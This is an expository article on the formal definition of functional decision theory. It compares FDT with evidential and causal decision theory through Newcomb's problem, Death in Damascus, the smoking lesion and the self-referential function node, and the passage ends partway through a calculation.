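# The formal definition of functional decision theory: choosing by intervening on a decision function

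## Expected utility and the evidential and causal rules

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what she believes and what she wants. For over fifty years philosophers have argued over two rules. An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) picks the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) picks the action that would cause the best results. Functional decision theory (FDT) is a newer rival to both. An FDT agent treats her choice as the output of a mathematical function, asks what would follow from each possible output, and chooses the one with the best expected result.

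Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put FDT into one equation in a paper named after the theory. They posted it on the preprint server arXiv in October 2017 and revised it in May 2018. A philosophy journal rejected the paper after a round of revisions, according to *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee's account. Soares and Levinstein (2017) presented FDT in a shorter companion paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, at a workshop in Seattle in May 2017, and *The Journal of Philosophy* published a revised version, Levinstein and Soares (2020). The companion grew out of material cut from early drafts of the longer paper, according to MIRI's *New paper* announcement of October 2017. FDT's forerunners, according to MIRI's *New paper* announcement of March 2017, are Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which dates from 2009, and Wei Dai's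 updateless decision theory. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares also mention related ideas from the philosophers Wolfgang Spohn, Christopher Meacham and David Gauthier.

### Expected utility

EDT, CDT and FDT agents all maximize expected utility. The agent assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number that represents how much she wants it. For each action, she multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the products. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Her utility is 1 if she studies and passes, −8 if she studies and fails, 5 if she passes without studying, and −2 if she fails without studying. She thinks she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not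 studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

Had she used a single probability of passing for both options, not studying would have won whatever that probability was, because 5 beats 1 and −2 beats −8. So the probability of an outcome has to vary with the action in the right way, and what the right way is divides the theories. Yudkowsky and Soares, drawing on a 1978 paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, write the common part like this:

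EU(a) = Σⱼ P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) · U(oⱼ)  (1)

Here a is an action from a finite set, and o₁, o₂ and so on are the possible outcomes. The agent's observation history, x, is everything she has seen so far. U(oⱼ) is the utility of outcome oⱼ, bounded so that the sum is finite. P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) is the probability that oⱼ would occur in the hypothetical scenario where the agent does a after seeing x.

On Yudkowsky and Soares's account the hooked arrow is the only thing in dispute. The three kinds of agent value outcomes in the same way and do the same arithmetic, but they read "if a were done, o would result" differently. (James Joyce's representation theorem of 1999, on which the two rely here, leaves the same term open.)

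In ordinary speech, "if" has more than one reading. Suppose a sensible person can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If you learn that she took the $1, you will guess that she had a reason, perhaps a strange man nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. Yet if she were to take the $1 instead of the $100, she would be $99 poorer. The guess about the strange man comes from an indicative supposition, in which you add a claim to your beliefs and adjust the rest to fit. The $99 loss comes from a subjunctive supposition, in which you change one fact and work out what would have followed.

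### A world-model and its altered copies

Yudkowsky and Soares turn these readings into procedures with a two-step template. The agent first has a world-model M of her situation, which could be a loose set of beliefs and intuitions, a full probability distribution, or a neural network's approximation of one. Then, for each action a, she alters a copy of M to build a hypothetical that represents how the world might look if she did a. She calculates the expected utility in each hypothetical and takes the action with the highest.

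They liken hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper. The agent doesn't believe them and can throw them away once she has chosen. A decision theorist who uses this template must specify what goes into M and how the agent gets from M to a hypothetical.

For an EDT agent, M is a probability distribution P updated on her observations. She builds each hypothetical by conditioning P on the act, which means discarding every possibility in which she does something else and rescaling the rest so that their probabilities sum to one.

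EDT(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)  (2)

ACT and OBS are the variables for her action and her observations, V is the utility of the outcome that occurs, and E is the expected value under P. The vertical bar means "given", and argmax selects the action that maximizes the quantity. One can read the formula as a constraint on the arrow in equation (1), as advice about what to believe and how to suppose, or as a program that a machine could run on the inputs P and x. FDT builds on the idea of a program with definite inputs and a definite output.

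Conditioning needs only P, which is an advantage because philosophers still argue about what causation is. But it preserves every correlation in P, including accidental ones between the agent's choice and the rest of the world. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an agent who may take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray strikes her brain and makes her do the opposite of what she otherwise would have, and if she learns of this she has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose that, according to her world-model, she almost always takes the $1. Conditional on her taking the $100, a ray has almost certainly struck her, so that option is worth $100 − $1,000 = −$900. She therefore takes the $1, which makes her odd belief about herself true.

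The problem would be worse if she were certain of taking the $1. Every other action would then have probability zero, so she could not condition on it, and equation (2) excludes such actions from consideration. A defender of EDT may answer, perhaps rightly, that no sensible agent would start with that belief, but equation (2) does not rule it out.

### The do operator

A CDT agent's world-model has a second part, a graph G whose arrows run from causes to effects. She builds hypotheticals with the do operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. She sets a variable to the chosen value and cuts the arrows leading into it. She then follows the arrows leading out and recomputes every variable she reaches. All other variables keep their original probabilities.

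Suppose a fisherman sails whenever his barometer reads high and stays ashore whenever it reads low. Air pressure moves the needle and affects the weather. Pressure is low on 20% of days, and the needle always follows it. Storms come on 90% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days, or 26% of all days (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1). If the fisherman meets a storm at sea, he loses his boat. In the graph, arrows run from pressure to the needle and to the storm, from the needle to sailing, and from both sailing and the storm to the loss of the boat.

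If all we know is that the needle reads high, we calculate his chance of losing the boat by conditioning on that reading. A high reading means high pressure, so the chances of a storm and of losing the boat are both 10%.

Suppose instead that a child has jammed the needle at "high". The operation do(NEEDLE = high) cuts the arrow from pressure to needle, so the reading is no longer evidence about the pressure, and the chance of a storm stays at 26%. Sailing is downstream of the needle, so the fisherman sails. Losing the boat is further downstream, and its chance is also 26%.

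The CDT agent treats her own action as the jammed needle and her observations as ordinary readings:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)  (3)

To explain how the agent gets G, Yudkowsky and Soares refer to Pearl's work on learning causal structure from data. If she is unsure which graph is right, she can use the fuller formula in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which averages the action's value across the candidate graphs, weighted by each graph's probability. Causal decision theorists have other ways of writing their rule, some without graphs. Yudkowsky and Soares use the graph only for the independence relations it encodes, so any version of CDT that agrees on which variables are independent of the act will give the same answers.

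### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard test case for these rules in 1960, and Robert Nozick brought it into philosophy in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already predicted her choice and left. Box B holds the million if the predictor expected her to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. The agent knows all this and cares only about the money.

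| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent conditions on each act. The probability that box B is full is 0.99 given that she one-boxes and 0.01 given that she two-boxes.

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 for the first figure, but give $990,000 when they run the same numbers for FDT.) With these payoffs, an EDT agent takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

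In the CDT agent's graph, her predisposition causes both her act and the prediction, and the prediction determines what is in box B. No arrow runs from the act to the box. When she applies do to ACT, she cuts the link between her predisposition and her act, so the probability p that box B is full is the same in both hypotheticals.

One box: p × $1,000,000

Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

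Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever p is, so the CDT agent takes both boxes. If she knows how she reasons, she also expects the predictor to have foreseen this, so p is about 0.01. Her expected values are then $10,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. The EDT agent also values two-boxing at $11,000. They disagree only about one-boxing, which the EDT agent values at $990,000 and the CDT agent at $10,000.

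The unknown p doesn't affect the choice here because two-boxing is better in both columns of the table, but in other problems the probability matters. In the version of Death in Damascus in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Death tells the agent that he is coming for her tomorrow. He is a perfect predictor and has already settled on a city. She can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and she values her life at $1,000. If she is 90% sure that she will stay, she is 90% sure that Death will be in Damascus, so by the causal rule staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899. But once she thinks she will probably flee, she has to expect Death in Aleppo, and staying starts to look better. On Joyce's account of such cases, her credence settles where the two options tie, at a 50.05% chance of staying. Because Death predicts perfectly, she dies either way, and she pays the $1 about half the time.

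*Tournament Decision Theory* reports that most decision theorists have come to favour two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. David Lewis gave their reason in *Why Ain'cha Rich*: whether or not the million is already there, someone who takes one box ends up a thousand poorer than if he had taken both. Stalnaker (1980) conceded that a two-boxer should bet against finding the million and a one-boxer should bet on it, but held that choosing differently would have changed only the fair odds, not the facts. Another argument for two-boxing is that a friend who had seen inside box B and wanted you to do well would tell you to take both boxes, whether box B was empty or full.

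One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million dollars, while nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand. Two-boxers usually reply that the predictor gave the one-boxers better options to begin with, just as people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but didn't get rich by upgrading. Another problem for EDT is that its agents will pay to avoid information. If the predictor threatens to reveal what is in box B unless an EDT agent pays $100,000, she will pay, because she would take both boxes after seeing the contents, whatever they were, and her taking both is strong evidence that box B is empty.

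Yudkowsky and Soares want a decision rule that gets the million in Newcomb's problem by taking one box, but that doesn't act on accidental correlations as EDT does. They argue that both EDT and CDT fail because their agents construct hypotheticals badly. When the EDT agent imagines acting differently, she preserves too many correlations. The CDT agent preserves too few, because she imagines changing her choice while a 99% accurate prediction of that choice stays the same.

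## The equation and how an agent computes it

An FDT agent builds each hypothetical by supposing that her decision function has a certain output, and she lets her act follow from that. Her decision function is the mathematical function from beliefs, goals and observations to an action that her reasoning computes. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the rule like this:

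FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a))  (4)

The symbols x, a, V, E and argmax mean what they did in equations (2) and (3).

An FDT agent's P and G include more than a CDT agent's. P has variables for the outputs of mathematical functions as well as for physical events. One variable might stand for the value of 6288 + 1048, and an agent who is competent at arithmetic will assign most of her probability to 7336. Another, the function node, stands for the output of her own decision function and is written FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲). The dependency graph G has arrows for logical as well as causal dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has an accurate G and leave open how she could get one.

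Goals aren't a separate input because V is a variable in P. Two agents with the same beliefs about the facts but different utilities therefore have different Ps, and so different function nodes.

### The steps

Read as a program, equation (4) runs as follows.

1. Take P, G and x as inputs.
2. Find the function node, which is the variable in P with the name FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲).
3. Pick an action a, make a copy of the world-model, and set the function node to a in the copy.
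4. Follow the arrows of G out of the function node. Recompute each variable they lead to, using the new values of any variables already changed. Leave all other variables with the probabilities they had.
5. Calculate the expected utility in the copy.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every other action, and return the action with the highest total.

A person can do this calculation by hand for a small problem. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that it would be hopeless with a variable for every belief and an entry for every possible action. They study the idealized agent because they expect, but don't try to prove, that rough approximations of EDT, CDT and FDT would differ in much the same ways as the exact versions do.

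*Cheating Death in Damascus* gives a simpler version of the equation that omits x and sums over states of the world instead of using E. Its slogan for the rule is "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action."

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem the agent sees nothing relevant before she chooses, so we can drop x. Her world-model needs variables for her act, the prediction, the contents of box B, and whether the predictor is right this time, which has a 99% chance. Arrows run from the function node to the act and the prediction, from the predictor's accuracy to the prediction, and from the prediction to the contents of box B. The act and the contents of box B together determine her winnings.

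She makes two copies of this model and sets the function node differently in each.

| Variable | Function node set to "one box" | Function node set to "two boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Her act | Takes box B only | Takes both boxes |
| Predictor is accurate | 99% (unchanged) | 99% (unchanged) |
| Predictor expects one-boxing | 99% | 1% |
| Box B is full | 99% | 1% |

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

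Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box. The act and the prediction move together because both are downstream of the variable she set.

The EDT agent gets the same two figures by conditioning. In this problem, the correlation between the act and the prediction comes entirely from the function node, so an agent who sets that node preserves all of it. The FDT agent therefore switches to one-boxing, as the EDT agent does, once the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%.

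Death in Damascus takes even less arithmetic. Death's location, like the prediction, is downstream of the function node. If the FDT agent sets the node to "stay", Death is in Damascus and she dies with her money, which is worth $0. If she sets it to "flee", Death is in Aleppo and she dies having paid for the trip, which is worth −$1, so she stays. The CDT agent had to know how likely she was to stay before she could value either option, and her answer then changed that likelihood. The FDT agent doesn't use this likelihood, because she overwrites it each time she sets the node.

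### Two changes from the causal rule

Equation (4) differs from CDT's equation (3) in the variable the agent sets and in what she does with x.

A CDT agent sets ACT, a variable for what her body does, which leaves any prediction of her reasoning unchanged. An FDT agent sets the output of her decision function, a variable upstream of ACT, which changes her act and anything else that depends on the same function.

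Often the agent's act is the only variable that depends directly on the function node. In that case an FDT agent behaves just like a CDT agent, as *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, EDT agrees too if everything that correlates with the act, apart from the function node itself, does so because the act causes it. If studying itself accounts for the difference in pass rates, the student deciding whether to study for her exam is in this position, and she studies under all three rules.

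*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) treats FDT as a version of CDT with two changes. The agent chooses a decision rule instead of an act, so she sets a variable further back in the graph G, and she uses a logical notion of causation instead of a physical one, which gives G its logical arrows. In Newcomb's problem the first change is enough to make her take one box, even if every arrow in G represents physical causation, because the predictor's forecast is physically downstream of the rule she sets.

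Suppose an agent and her exact psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The agent's rule doesn't physically cause her twin's, so no arrow joins them in a purely causal graph. Even if she intervenes on her rule in that graph, she finds defecting $1,000 better, whatever probability she gives to her twin's cooperating. In a graph with logical arrows, both acts depend on one function node, so she gets $1,000,000 by setting it to "cooperate" and $1,000 by setting it to "defect". She therefore cooperates, but only because the graph has an arrow that no physical account of the situation would include. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* concludes that adding such an arrow calls for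 something like a formal theory of logical causation.

The other change is in how the agent uses observations. A CDT agent conditions on what she observes, whereas an FDT agent leaves P unchanged and uses her observations to determine which node to set. She sets FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) if she observes x and FDT(P̲, G̲, y̲) if she observes y.

Suppose an agent looks out of the window and then decides whether to take an umbrella. Before looking, she thinks there is a 30% chance of rain. In the rain, having an umbrella is worth 5 to her and having none is worth −10. She sees rain. If she is a CDT agent, she conditions on the rain, which raises its probability to 1, and compares 5 with −10.

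The FDT agent's world-model has two function nodes, one for her output when she sees rain and one for her output when she sees dry weather. The node that matches the weather controls her act. After seeing rain, she sets the rain node. The utility she expects if the day is dry is s.

Umbrella: 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × s = 1.5 + 0.7s

No umbrella: 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × s = −3 + 0.7s

The umbrella is better by 4.5 whatever s is. This is 30% of the CDT agent's margin of 15, so both agents choose the umbrella. They can choose differently only if the agent's output on one observation affects what she is likely to observe, as it can when someone predicts her response and acts on the prediction.

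### A model that contains its own name

The function node has a peculiar name. It includes P, and P is the world-model that the node belongs to.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the underline for what they call dequoting, which inserts a value into a name. If x is 3, then Zx̲ is the name Z3, and if x is 4, the same expression is the name Z4. So FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) stands for a very long name that contains a full description of the agent's beliefs, her graph and her observations. If any of these changes, the expression refers to a different variable.

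This looks as though it leads to a regress. If P contains a name that contains a description of P, then the description must contain the name too, which contains another description, and so on. No finite object could hold a complete written-out copy of itself plus anything else. But it can hold instructions for producing one. Here is an instruction in English that does this:

Write the following words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write the following words, then write them again in quotation marks:"

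Anyone who obeys it ends up with exactly that line on the page. The words inside the quotation marks do double duty, once as something to write and once as something to quote. A program that prints its own text in this way is called a quine, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. In the programming language Python, one line is enough:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The string s is a template for the whole line, with a gap at %r. The print command fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and turns the doubled percent sign into a single one. The output is the line we started with.

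The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that the trick is completely general. His second recursion theorem appeared "unbilled" in a short note, with a two-line proof, according to Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*. Give every program a number, and write {e}(y) for what program number e outputs on input y. Let f be any computable function that takes a program number and an input. Then there is a program z such that, for every y,

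{z}(y) = f(z, y)

In other words, whatever one can compute from the text of a program, some program computes from its own text.

The proof needs one routine, S, which takes a program with two inputs and fixes the first of them. S(e, t) is the number of the program that behaves like e with its first input set to t, so {S(e, t)}(y) = {e}(t, y). Now let e be a program that takes t and y and computes f(S(t, t), y), and let z be S(e, e). Then:

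{z}(y) = {S(e, e)}(y) = {e}(e, y) = f(S(e, e), y) = f(z, y)

Moschovakis first uses the theorem to construct a Turing machine (a simple idealized computer) that starts on a blank tape and writes its own description.

For an FDT agent, we can take f to be the procedure "work out the description of this agent's world-model, find the variable whose name contains that description, and carry out steps 3 to 6". By Kleene's theorem, some program carries out this procedure using its own description. The world-model must be one that a program can write down, which is a mild restriction for a theory meant to run as an algorithm.

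Yudkowsky and Soares call the self-reference harmless, and they are right to the extent that Kleene's theorem lets the function refer to itself. But the theorem doesn't supply the node's probabilities or the arrows leading out of it.

### The node and the value

The agent can also have a variable for her function's output without knowing what that output is, just as a child can write "6288 + 1048 =" before working out the sum.

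The underlined expression, FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲), is a variable in the agent's world-model that she sets to each action in turn, while FDT(P, G, x) is the action she actually takes. In Newcomb's problem, she sets the variable to "one box" in one copy of the model and "two boxes" in the other, and the calculation then gives FDT(P, G, x) = "one box". Setting the variable to "two boxes" changes only a representation in her head, or in a computer's memory, and doesn't make her take two boxes.

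At most one of her hypotheticals can therefore match what she does. In an exchange MIRI published, Soares argues that this is true of any deterministic algorithm that compares options, because it considers several and carries out one. This is more awkward for FDT, since the options it rejects are outputs that a mathematical function could not have had.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* clarifies that FDT prescribes which act to perform, not which algorithm to have, even though the agent intervenes on her algorithm's output.

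### An agent who knows she will take one box

An FDT agent who understands her own theory can foresee that she will take one box and that the predictor will have worked this out. So before she acts, she is 99% sure that box B holds a million dollars. That confidence may seem to give her a reason to take both boxes.

If we keep the chance of a full box at 99% for both options, the sums favour it:

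One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000

But this is the CDT agent's calculation with p equal to 0.99. The FDT agent is 99% confident that the box is full because she believes her function outputs "one box". To evaluate two-boxing by equation (4), she sets the function node to "two boxes", which replaces that belief. The prediction is downstream of the node, so she recomputes it, and the chance of a full box drops to 1%. The expected value of two-boxing is therefore $11,000, however sure she was beforehand that she would one-box.

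According to Yudkowsky and Soares, she thinks her act and the prediction depend on the same function, and that it would be a mistake to imagine one changing without the other. She doesn't believe, or need to believe, that her act affects the past.

This answers the charge that FDT is unstable, meaning that an agent who followed it would persuade herself to abandon it. It won't convince a two-boxer, who agrees that the FDT agent will leave the $1,000 behind and thinks she is making a mistake. She still faces David Lewis's complaint that if the million is in the box, she could have had the thousand as well.

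Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the complaint assumes what it sets out to prove. Saying that she "could have had" both means imagining that her act changes while her decision function's output stays fixed, which they compare to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. Two-boxing is always better if "better whatever the state of the world" is defined by holding fixed everything the act doesn't cause, but one-boxing is always better if it is defined by holding fixed how the prediction depends on the function. They conclude that each decision theory has its own notion of dominance and that none of these notions is neutral.

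That seems correct, but if the causal notion of dominance restates CDT, then the $11,000 figure equally restates FDT. Someone who rejects the arrow from the function to the prediction has no reason to accept that figure.

### Options with zero probability

Even if the FDT agent is certain that she will one-box, equation (4) still gives her a value for two-boxing. An EDT agent with the same certainty can't compute that value, because conditioning on two-boxing would mean dividing by its probability, which is zero.

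So she takes whichever option she was certain of. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Spohn with observing that a sufficiently extreme prior can make an EDT agent do anything.

An agent who uses the *do* operator replaces the node's old probabilities with a probability of 1 on the value she is testing, then recomputes the variables downstream. She doesn't divide by the probability of the option. In Yudkowsky and Soares's model of Newcomb's problem, functions with an entry for every case connect the variables. If the agent is a two-boxer and the predictor is accurate, the entry for the prediction is "two boxes". The agent can look this up even if she is sure the case will never occur.

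This depends on her having those functions. If her world-model were only a table of joint probabilities with arrows between the variables, she would have to condition on two-boxing to find out how the predictor responds to it, which would again mean conditioning on an event with probability zero.

The same holds when the probability is tiny instead of zero. In the earlier choice between $1 and $100, with the $1,000 check-up for anyone hit by a cosmic ray, suppose rays flip one choice in a million. Whether a ray strikes doesn't depend on the agent's decision function, so the chance is one in a million in both hypotheticals.

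Function node set to "$100": 0.999999 × $100 + 0.000001 × ($1 − $1,000) ≈ $99.999

Function node set to "$1": 0.999999 × $1 + 0.000001 × ($100 − $1,000) ≈ $0.999

She takes the $100. In the MIRI exchange, Soares concludes from this that one can't steer a CDT or an FDT agent by planting beliefs about what she is going to do. If an EDT agent is told that she takes the $100 only when a ray has hit her, she will behave in a way that makes it true. A CDT or an FDT agent who is told the same thing will take the $100 anyway, which makes it false.

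### Where the agent's beliefs about her choice come from

P still needs a probability for the function node, and equation (4) gives no method for choosing it. Yudkowsky and Soares note in an aside about EDT that if an agent has beliefs about her own actions, P must assign probabilities to claims about what her rule will output when its input is P. The output and an accurate P therefore depend on each other. They suggest that she may need a ratification procedure like Richard Jeffrey's, which is roughly a test of whether an option still looks best to an agent who is confident that she will take it.

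The circularity is easiest to see for CDT in Death in Damascus, where equation (3) returns one choice whenever P assigns high probability to the other. Soares says that a machine built to follow the plain causal equation would either loop forever or crash. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent that avoids both can keep a false belief about where it is going, stop after some number of rounds and follow the last result, or randomize.

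FDT avoids that particular loop. In Newcomb's problem, equation (4) returns "one box" whatever probability the agent starts with for the function node, because she overwrites that probability in both hypotheticals. She can therefore work out the answer first and fill in the probability afterwards. Filling it in changes P, which makes it a new input with a differently named function node. This does no harm here, because the answer for the new input is also "one box", so a P that puts nearly all its probability on "one box" is accurate about the function's output on that same P.

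The agent overwrites only one function node at a time, so her beliefs about her output on other observations stay in P and enter the sums. In the umbrella example, s entered the sums this way but cancelled out. Yudkowsky and Soares leave similar probabilities unspecified in two of their own worked problems, and show that the agent chooses the same act whatever their values. They don't show that this holds in general, and it doesn't hold in problems where her outputs on different observations have to fit together.

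The output of a fixed function on a fixed input is a mathematical fact. Idealized accounts of rational belief usually require P to give probability 1 to every mathematical truth, but then the agent would need to be certain of her choice before she had computed it. Equation (4) could still be used with such a P, because do can be applied to options of probability zero, but somebody would have to solve her decision problem before writing P down. If P may be uncertain about mathematics, the agent needs some account of what makes that uncertainty reasonable. Yudkowsky and Soares point to a literature on the subject that goes back to the 1980s, but don't commit themselves to a particular theory.

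The computation is harder still when other agents are involved. In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If each player forms her beliefs by simulating the other, each simulation contains another simulation, and neither player ever finishes. In the MIRI exchange, Soares describes a fix called a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions, sometimes at random, about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same device. With its help, players who know each other's source code can always reach stable beliefs about each other, and in ordinary games those beliefs correspond to the equilibria that game theorists already use. In matching pennies, each expects the other to play heads half the time. But the players in that result follow CDT. Soares explains that MIRI's researchers used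 CDT partly because they had no general algorithm for working out what would follow if a logical fact were different, and equation (4) requires one.

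## The graph of what depends on the function

When an FDT agent sets the function node, the only other variables that change are those downstream of it in G. Two agents can therefore agree about every probability and payoff, both follow equation (4), and still choose differently because their graphs have different arrows. G has to show how the world would differ if the agent's decision function had a different output, and how those differences would affect the outcomes she cares about.

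### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation behind these arrows subjunctive dependence, and explain it with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows 7336 too, even if the machines have different designs and no signal passes between them. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function.

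The two calculators' displays would match even if the machines were on different sides of the universe and humans and aliens appeared to have discovered arithmetic independently. This makes it hard to attribute the match to a common cause, such as the history that calculators on Earth share. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what a function is or whether it exists apart from the machines. They describe both machines as depending on a function, instead of on each other, because that is easier to explain.

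Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator shows, her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something else if the display had been different. A coincidental match between two things does not make one subjunctively dependent on the other. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the Tokyo calculator would still have been pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

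### From copies to arrows

To draw G, the agent looks for everything in her world-model that computes her decision function or contains an accurate model of it, and draws an arrow from the function node to each. One arrow goes to her own act. If she has a psychological twin, another goes to the twin's act. An arrow also goes to the prediction in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has some representation of how she decides, such as a mental model, a page of notes or a computer simulation, even if the predictor isn't a copy of her. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares require all instances of a function to move in "subjunctive lock-step", meaning that if one would output a given action on a given input, so would the others.

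A function node can have arrows to many acts. Suppose ten agents who reason alike can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each gets $1,000,000 if all ten do. In an FDT agent's graph, one function node has arrows to all ten acts. She votes, because setting the node to "vote" makes everyone vote and leaves her with $999,000, while setting it to "stay home" leaves her with nothing. A CDT agent votes only if she already thinks it likely enough that the other nine will.

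The description of a decision problem doesn't always determine where the graph's arrows go. In a case from the philosopher Andy Egan, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but she is quite confident that only a psychopath would press it. Suppose she values a world without psychopaths at 10 and her own death at −100, and initially thinks there is a 5% chance that she is a psychopath.

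If being a psychopath is a matter of what one would do in various circumstances, then whether she is one depends on her decision function. When she sets the node to "press", she becomes a psychopath in that hypothetical and dies, which is worth −100, so she doesn't press the button. If psychopathy is instead a fixed condition that doesn't depend on her function, her probability of being a psychopath remains 5%, and pressing is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so she presses. Levinstein and Soares find the first graph more natural but mention the second as a possible model. Equation (4) works equally well with either.

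### A fallible predictor

If the predictor were perfect, the prediction would copy the function node. The separate variable for her accuracy allows for mistakes. The prediction matches the function's output if she is accurate and is the opposite output if she isn't.

We can now work out how accurate the predictor has to be. Let r be the probability that she is right.

One box: r × $1,000,000

Two boxes: (1 − r) × $1,001,000 + r × $1,000 = $1,001,000 − r × $1,000,000

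One-boxing is better when r × $2,000,000 exceeds $1,001,000, which means when r is above 0.5005. This is the 50.05% threshold.

The calculation assumes that the predictor is equally good at spotting one-boxers and two-boxers. To drop that assumption, let f₁ be the chance that box B is full if the agent sets the node to "one box", and f₂ the chance if she sets it to "two boxes". One-boxing is worth f₁ × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth f₂ × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so she takes one box whenever f₁ exceeds f₂ by more than 0.001. If there is no arrow from the node to the prediction, f₁ equals f₂ and she takes both boxes, no matter how good the predictor's record is.

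A good record shows that predictions and choices go together, but that isn't enough to establish that the prediction would have changed if the function's output had been different. *Cheating Death in Damascus* considers a predictor who runs a decent but imperfect approximation of the agent. Levinstein and Soares think the approximation's output should still vary with hers, but they admit that this requires a theory of similarity between algorithms, which nobody has fully worked out. The accuracy variable represents only how often the prediction matches her function's output, so she needs some other reason to draw an arrow from the function to the prediction.

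### The smoking lesion

The philosopher Brian Skyrms published the smoking lesion problem in 1980. It is set in an imaginary world where smoking doesn't cause cancer. A lesion of the arteries makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. An agent who can't tell whether she has the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

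Yudkowsky and Soares, following Gibbard and Harper, point out that the probabilities are the same as in Newcomb's problem under different names.

| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|
| Disposed to take one box | No lesion |
| Disposed to take two boxes | Lesion |
| Predictor expects one-boxing | No cancer |
| Predictor expects two-boxing | Cancer |
| Box B full | Agent lives |
| Box B empty | Agent dies |
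| Takes one box | Refrains |
| Takes both boxes | Smokes |

An EDT agent needs only the probabilities, so she calculates the same values as before, $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, and refrains. A CDT agent can also reuse her graph, because her act causes neither the prediction nor the cancer, and she smokes. Gibbard and Harper concluded that a rational agent can't both take one box and smoke.

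An FDT agent can do both, because she can't reuse her graph from Newcomb's problem. That graph has an arrow from the function node to the prediction, and after the renaming the arrow would go to the cancer. But a tumour doesn't compute her decision function or contain a model of it.

Yudkowsky argued in 2010 that Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem differ even for a CDT agent. Before the predictor makes its prediction, she would accept a binding commitment to take one box, because this makes the predictor much more likely to fill the box. She would turn down a binding commitment not to smoke, even if the cancer hasn't yet spread, because it wouldn't improve her chance of survival.

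Deleting the arrow to the cancer leaves the graph incomplete, because the lesion still has to affect whether the agent smokes. It can't do this by changing the function node, because no lesion can alter a mathematical fact. So Yudkowsky and Soares let the lesion determine which function she runs.

In the smoking lesion problem, the agent has two possible utility functions. She values smoking at $1,000 if she has the lesion and at −$1 if she doesn't. Her utilities are part of P, so there are two possible world-models, P_S with the smoker's tastes and P_R with the refrainer's, and a function node for each. The node for P_S controls her act if she has the lesion, and the node for P_R controls it if she doesn't. She can't tell by introspection which one she is using.

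Suppose she does have the lesion, so she is computing FDT(P_S, G). Let p be the probability she gives to having it, and q the probability she gives to the other function outputting "smoke". She sets the node for P_S to each option in turn, and neither setting changes p.

Smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

Refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

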